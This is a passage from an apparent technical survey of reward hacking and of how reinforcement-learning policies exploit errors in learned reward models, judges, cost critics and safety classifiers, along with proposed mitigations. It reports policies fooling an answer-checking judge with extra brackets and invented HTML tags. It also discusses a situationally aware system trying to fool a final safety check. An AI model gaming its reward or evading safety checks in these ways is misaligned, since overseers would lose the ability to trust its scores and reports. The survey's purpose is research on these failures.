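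Adv-RM needs no new human labels, but it has to assume that the adversarial answers are bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement justifies this assumption. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for adversarial ones. Very large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but small differences in disagreement are mostly noise. This may limit how much an ensemble gains by subtracting its standard deviation from every score.

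After retraining, policies could train two to three times as long before their quality declined. Their best quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The two rounds of attack and retraining tripled the compute required, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policies worse, probably because the pairs were too similar.

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeded. This shows that the new reward model resists that attack, but other searches may still succeed. The attack can't find answers that both models overrate. If both score a bad answer at 3, the attacker gets a reward of 3 − 10 × 3 = −27 and learns to avoid it. A policy in ordinary training is scored only by R₁, so it would be rewarded for the same answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

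The attacker is also a single language model trained with one method, and a different attacker might produce kinds of answers that this one never samples. The first round of attacks supports this concern, since attacks that worked on one reward model mostly failed on the others. A reward model can therefore resist one set of attacks and still have its own weaknesses.

### A certificate for the direction of an update

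Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and ask how easily each of its judgments could reverse. In the group method from the background section, an answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. If the advantage has the wrong sign, training moves the policy in the wrong direction.

Most reward models end with a layer that multiplies a vector of features h by weights w and adds a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract the group's average, so the advantage of answer j is

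A = w · (h_j − h̄),

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. If the weights change by a vector v, the advantage changes by v · (h_j − h̄). This is at most the length of v times the length of h_j − h̄, and it reaches that size when v points straight along or against h_j − h̄. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

If an answer has an advantage of 0.6 and its features lie at a distance of 2 from the group's average, the radius Δ is 0.6/2 = 0.3. No change to the last layer's weights with a norm below 0.3 can reverse the advantage's sign. Ono and colleagues relate this to randomized smoothing, but the formula is exact and needs no random samples.

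SignCert-PO assumes that the reward model's weights could be wrong by up to ε and replaces each advantage A with its worst case, (1 − ε/Δ)A, where Δ is the smallest error that could flip the advantage's sign. If Δ is 0.3, an advantage of 0.6 becomes 0.3 with ε = 0.15. With ε = 0.45 it becomes −0.3, so the update makes the answer less probable even though the reward model scores it above average. The algorithm sets ε so that a chosen share of the answers in each batch have Δ below ε, which reverses their updates. That share was 40 percent in one set of tests, and it does not depend on how accurate the reward model is.

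The certificate covers only changes to the last layer. It doesn't cover errors in the features, which come from the rest of the network, or answers outside the current group, and it doesn't test whether the score is correct. If the features make long answers score highly, a long and useless answer can have a large advantage and a large radius. Still, in practice, the advantages of answers with a larger radius more often had the same sign under the gold model. The radius also predicted which signs would stay the same under random changes to the whole network (the rank correlation was 0.72).

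Ono and colleagues compared the trained policies' answers with reference answers, using a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The ensemble had three reward models. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO uses the reward model's training data to estimate its uncertainty:

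| Task and policy | Before | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Better of BSPO and AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
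| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO performed best in five of the six settings, but some margins were small, and several of the competing results came from a single run. The gains were largest where the reward model had little preference data. The researchers also chose the configuration of each method that the judge scored highest, which developers without a gold model couldn't do.

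SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a very weak penalty, its gold score collapsed just as it did under ordinary training. With a stronger penalty on the smallest Pythia model, its final gold score was higher than the highest score ordinary training reached at any point, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it.

### Preferring flat maxima

An overrated answer may owe its score to an accidental detail, such as unusual formatting, and lose it when that detail changes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore steer training away from such sharp peaks. Their method maximizes

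J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the policy's average proxy reward, ∇J is its slope with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the slope, moves the weights a small way along it, computes the slope again and compares the two.

The theoretical argument has three steps. First, the penalty favours maxima where small changes to the policy's weights barely change the reward. Second, at such maxima, small changes to the policy's actions also tend to have little effect on the score. Third, if the true reward changes slowly between similar actions, any proxy that changes quickly between them must be wrong about at least some pairs, though a proxy that changes slowly can also be wrong.

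Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models of several sizes on AlpacaFarm and GSM8K. For GSM8K, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged the solutions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the win rate against reference answers on AlpacaFarm and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K:

| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
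| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger GSM8K policy ended up with almost no correct answers. The judge had the correct answer to every problem, but policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, giving the evaluator the answers to 1 percent of the problems was almost enough to prevent a collapse, so known answers can help, but only if the judge reliably uses them.

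The slope grew when the policy began to exploit the judge, so it could be a useful warning sign. Another result weakens the case for simply limiting a policy's distance from its starting point. *Reference resets* periodically replace the original policy with the current one as the reference for the KL penalty, so the policy can keep moving. On TL;DR, resets raised the smallest Pythia model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed KL penalty did as well. The researchers attribute this to flatter maxima, because the slope, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error all fell late in each period between resets.

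The theory suits continuous actions, such as torques, better than language. It assumes that actions are normally distributed and that the distance between them is meaningful, but changing one digit in a solution can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could favour flat regions where the reward model is wrong. They didn't observe this, but a reward model's general preference for longer answers could create such a region. Smooth critics have the same limitation, since a value estimate can be smooth and still be wrong.

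### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the proxy reward has a known correlation r with the true reward on the answers or actions of a reference policy, such as the policy before training. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with this correlation, without trying to find out where the proxy is wrong.

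The worst case has a simple form. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their average under the reference policy. Any true reward with correlation r then equals

r · proxy + √(1 − r²) · u,

where u has no correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's answers. The proxy carries no information about the average of u under a new policy, so the method assumes the least favourable u. If E is the new policy's average proxy score and χ² is its Pearson divergence from the reference policy, the true reward improves by at least

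r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²).

Applying this formula to best-of-N shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. With normally distributed proxy scores, the guaranteed improvement in standard deviations is:

| Candidates | r = 0.9 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| 16 | 0.70 | −1.16 |
| 100 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee peaks at about eight candidates and then falls, much like Gao and colleagues' curve. The actual reward may not fall at the same point, because the formula assumes the worst possible error. Still, the result shows that a high correlation on ordinary answers is not enough to justify a strong search.

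Liu and colleagues tested their method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a gridworld, and on a language model. The language-model test used a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The method achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes χ² directly, and its true rewards were competitive. The worst-case comparison favours the new method because it maximizes worst-case reward. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

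The guarantee depends on r, which developers can't measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the language model. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the policy produces answers that the reference policy never would, because the correlation places no limit on those answers' true reward.

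ORPO also has to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so it trains another network, a discriminator, to tell their behaviour apart. In the original version, the discriminator had too little training, and the policy still visited situations that the reference policy rarely or never reached. Longer training reduced the problem. But the discriminator is itself a learned model whose output affects the policy's objective, so the policy can gain from its errors too.

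## Learned safety models under optimization

A policy that must keep a safety model's predicted danger low gains from actions whose danger the model underestimates. Suppose the walking robot may use any gait with a predicted risk of falling of at most 0.10. One fast gait has a true risk of 0.20, but the model predicts 0.08. This gait meets the constraint and earns more reward than slower ones, so training selects it, and the robot falls twice as often as its designers allowed.

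A longer search is more likely to find a fast gait that passes because the model underestimates its risk. Suppose every fast gait has a true risk of 0.20, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A fast gait passes only if the model underestimates its risk by at least two standard deviations, which happens for about 2.3 percent of them. A search of 10 fast gaits has a 21 percent chance of finding one that passes, and a search of 100 has a 90 percent chance.

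A one-sided guarantee like the one for critics also holds for safety models. If the model never underestimates a policy's risk by more than e, any policy whose estimated risk is within the limit has a true risk of at most the limit plus e. Designers could subtract e from the limit to compensate. But in the example e is at least 0.12, which is more than the limit itself, so no gait would pass.

### Cost limits in reinforcement learning

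Constrained reinforcement learning gives each step a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for a fall. A second critic, Q_c, estimates the future cost, and the policy has to keep it below a limit d. The usual method, named after Lagrange, turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. The actor maximizes

Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d),

where Q_r is the ordinary critic. After each update, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ:

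λ ← max(0, λ + η(predicted cost − d)).

For the fast gait, with η = 10, the predicted risk of 0.08 lowers λ by 0.2 per update until λ reaches zero and the actor maximizes reward alone. The true risk of 0.20 would have raised λ by 1. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank actions correctly, but that the algorithm compares cost estimates with an absolute threshold. Subtracting the same amount from every predicted cost leaves the ranking unchanged but can let unsafe policies through.

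Whenever λ is above zero, the actor is also trained to lower the predicted cost. This favors actions whose cost is underestimated, by Thrun and Schwartz's argument with the sign reversed, and bootstrapping then spreads the underestimates to earlier states.

Wu and colleagues measured this effect in SAC with a Lagrangian penalty by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the actual costs. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often broke the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that two other algorithms also consistently underestimated cost, using averages over 1,000 episodes. They argue that underestimating cost does more harm than overestimating reward because it leads directly to unsafe actions. New data can correct the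 estimate, but the policy has to break the limit to collect it.

One remedy stores the states where violations occurred and adds an extra cost to similar states. It significantly reduced violations during training and kept returns comparable to those of other methods. However, the memory can't contain dangers the robot hasn't yet encountered.

Wu and colleagues instead use the average of several cost critics plus k standard deviations. With k = 2, this was roughly an upper bound on the true cost in their tests. It also rules out policies that are safe but uncertain, so they add a squared penalty that keeps the policy in one area long enough for new data to reduce the disagreement. The penalty changes the multiplier in the actor's update to

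max(0, λ − c(d − predicted cost)).

With a multiplier λ = 2, c = 10 and a cost limit d = 0.10, a predicted cost of 0.30 immediately raises λ to 4, and one of 0.05 lowers it to 1.5. The combined method broke the limit less often during training. But as in other ensembles, its critics can all fail to predict the same danger.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give underestimated cost as a reason why most safe reinforcement learning algorithms don't reuse old data. Their cost critics predict a range of possible costs, and the algorithm discards the lowest predictions before it computes the training targets. It also shortens exploratory steps that would take the predicted cost over the limit. With a predicted cost of 6, a limit of 10 and a predicted rise of 8 per unit of step length, the step can be at most 0.5 units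 long. But if the cost actually rises by 16 per unit, that step takes it to 14. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't control costs effectively while the critics are inaccurate, especially early in training.

### Conservative safety critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reverses the sign of the extra term in conservative Q-learning. Its critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, and training raises this prediction for the policy's actions and lowers it for recorded ones. The resulting prediction is the target plus α · (π(a)/π_data(a) − 1), a term that conservative Q-learning subtracts. If the target for a lunge is 0.08, lunges are five times as frequent under the policy as in the data, and α = 0.05, the predicted risk rises to 0.28. Actions that are less frequent under the policy than in the data get predictions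 below their targets, so the critic isn't cautious about every action.

The algorithm uses the critic twice. During training, the predicted risk enters a Lagrangian penalty. When the robot acts, the algorithm draws 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none falls below the safety threshold. This is best-of-100 sampling, except that it selects the lowest score instead of the highest. If the candidates are equally dangerous and their errors are independent, the critic's error on the chosen action lies about 2.5 standard deviations below its average error, so the deliberate overestimate has to be larger than that gap.

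Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, an updated policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the permitted failure probability and ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much the policy's actions add to the risk, δ limits the KL divergence between successive policies, and ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. If the critic underestimates instead, Δ is negative and the bound rises. The last term can also far exceed 1, the largest possible probability. It is 140 when γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The theorem therefore shows which errors matter, but its bound is useful only when policy updates are very small or Δ is very large.

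The experiments are more encouraging. Two tasks required steering through a maze with traps, two required pushing a block with a robot arm, and one required a four-legged robot to walk without falling. The method had up to 50 percent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. A safety critic based on ensemble disagreement also brought failures close to zero, but later in training.

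Failures still occurred when the permitted probability of failure was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training, and the failure rate fell quickly after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable in this setting because the critic must learn from failures what is dangerous.

### A bound on predicted hazard

Offline learning avoids accidents during training, but it can't correct an underestimate of an action's danger by trying the action. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that trains a *hazard critic* to predict the worst violation that will follow an action. A state counts as −1 without a violation and 25 with one, and the algorithm treats an action as safe if its predicted hazard is zero or below. To make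 underestimates less likely, it trains two hazard critics and uses the higher prediction.

In states that appear safe, the actor learns with the same kind of objective as TD3+BC. Its training target â is an action that raises the predicted reward without moving far from the recorded action a. If w is the weight of the reward and the predicted reward changes by at most L_reward per unit of action, the distance from a to â is at most w · L_reward/2. If the predicted hazard changes by at most L_hazard per unit, the paper's Proposition 1 follows:

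predicted hazard(â) ≤ predicted hazard(a) + L_hazard · distance ≤ w · L_reward · L_hazard/2.

The last step holds because the predicted hazard of the recorded action is at most zero. With w = 0.1, L_reward = 3 and L_hazard = 4, the target's predicted hazard is at most 0.6, so the bound permits targets that the critic would classify as unsafe.

The proposition doesn't limit the true hazard. The bound holds even if the critic predicts −1 for a recorded action that actually leads to a violation. As with the distance bound for smooth critics, extending it to the true hazard would require limits on the critic's error at a and on how fast the true hazard changes. But in a deterministic simulator, the exact hazard is either −1 or 25, so it jumps wherever a slightly different action turns a safe outcome into a violation, and no finite Lipschitz constant allows such a jump.

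Keswani and colleagues state that the bound also applies only to training targets. At run time, the policy generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a predicted hazard above zero, and executes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it executes the candidate with the lowest predicted hazard. To test the critic, the researchers examined the steps that preceded a violation in the same episode. On three tasks, the critic had classified the executed action as safe in 12.5, 22.1 and 25.7 percent of these steps. In the other steps, it had rejected all 16 candidates but the robot still had to act, so a better critic alone might not have prevented those violations.

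Even so, the method met the cost limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. These limits allow an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, so a policy can meet them and still commit violations. Searching more candidates did no harm in these tests. Increasing the number from 1 to 64 reduced Walker2d's cost from 50 to 31 percent of the limit and Hopper's from 40 percent to zero. The candidates came from a policy trained to stay close to the data, where the hazard critic is most likely to be accurate.

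### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A *control barrier function* B gives each state a number, and it must be negative in every unsafe state. It also has to satisfy a condition that lets the system remain where B is zero or higher. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under control u, the condition is

∇B(x) · f(x) + max_u [∇B(x) · g(x)u] + αB(x) ≥ 0

wherever B is zero or higher, for some positive α. At the edge of this region, where B = 0, some permitted control must stop B from falling.

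Suppose a current carries a boat toward rocks at 0.3 metres per second, and the boat's engine can push it away at up to 0.5. If B is the distance to the rocks, the engine can make B rise by 0.2 metres per second at the edge, so the condition holds. The boat can stay off the rocks forever if its controller uses the engine in time. But if the current is really 0.6 metres per second, the boat will hit the rocks despite the proof, because the proof assumed a current of 0.3.

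A neural network can learn B, but the condition must still be proved. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check it with linear bounds on the network, its slopes and the dynamics, and split regions where the bounds are inconclusive. Their method needs known dynamics of the form above and a limited range of controls. It certified all six test networks over the whole state space, on systems that included several with two state dimensions and a cart with a pole, with four. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, and the longest run took 36 minutes and examined about 3 million regions. On one problem, their method took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 for an older solver.

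These systems are still much smaller than the walker, but within the modelled system, the proof rules out errors in which B underestimates danger. If a filter blocks every control that would violate the condition, a policy therefore can't gain from such errors, as it could with an ordinary safety model.

A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and has to fall at every step:

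V(next state) < V(current state).

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the policy, the dynamics and V into one function and bounds the change in V over a whole region of states. The dynamics model can be a neural network, and a policy can still exploit that network's errors.

### Training on a safety score or keeping it for checks

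Where no such proof is available, developers have to decide how much to optimize against the safety model. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk that a main AI system will exploit a helper model. It rates this risk as high when the helper is a learned reward model that supplies the training signal, and as low to medium when the helper only audits the main system. These ratings are subjective, but they fit the experiments with critics, where training searches for the critic's errors at every update.

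If developers train a policy on the safety score, the policy learns which actions the safety model rates as dangerous. But training also selects for low predicted risk, which makes a low prediction weak evidence of safety. The score remains better evidence if developers use it only for checks, but then the policy learns nothing from it about avoiding danger. A robot that learns by trial and error may therefore have accidents that a safety critic could have prevented.

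Checks also lose value when developers act on the results. According to the article, using a check to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings puts some optimization pressure on the check, much as researchers can overfit to a test set. For example, a check might catch 90 percent of unsafe policies, while the training method produces only unsafe ones. If developers retrain with new settings until a policy passes, they have a 65 percent chance of accepting an unsafe one within ten attempts. A single final check avoids this, though the article warns that a system that understands its situation and has long-term goals might still try to fool it. That would be difficult with only partial knowledge of the check and no chance to practise.

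Developers can also train a policy with one safety model and check it with another, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes. The first model underestimated the fast gait's risk by 0.12. If the models' errors are normally distributed with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the second will underestimate the risk by 0.06 on average. Its average prediction will be 0.14, so the gait will usually fail the check. With a correlation of 0.9, the average prediction will be 0.092, and the gait will usually pass. A second model trained on the same data may therefore add little protection.

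The same choice arises with safety classifiers for language models. Optimizing a model against a classifier can teach it to produce harmless outputs or to produce harmful ones that the classifier misses. The classifier's harm score falls in both cases, so developers need other evidence to tell which happened.

Counting actual failures provides such evidence without relying on a model. In 100 simulated episodes, the fast gait would fall about 20 times, while a gait with a risk of 0.10 would fall at least 20 times only about 0.2 percent of the time. Rare failures require far more testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, developers need about 30,000 episodes without a failure.
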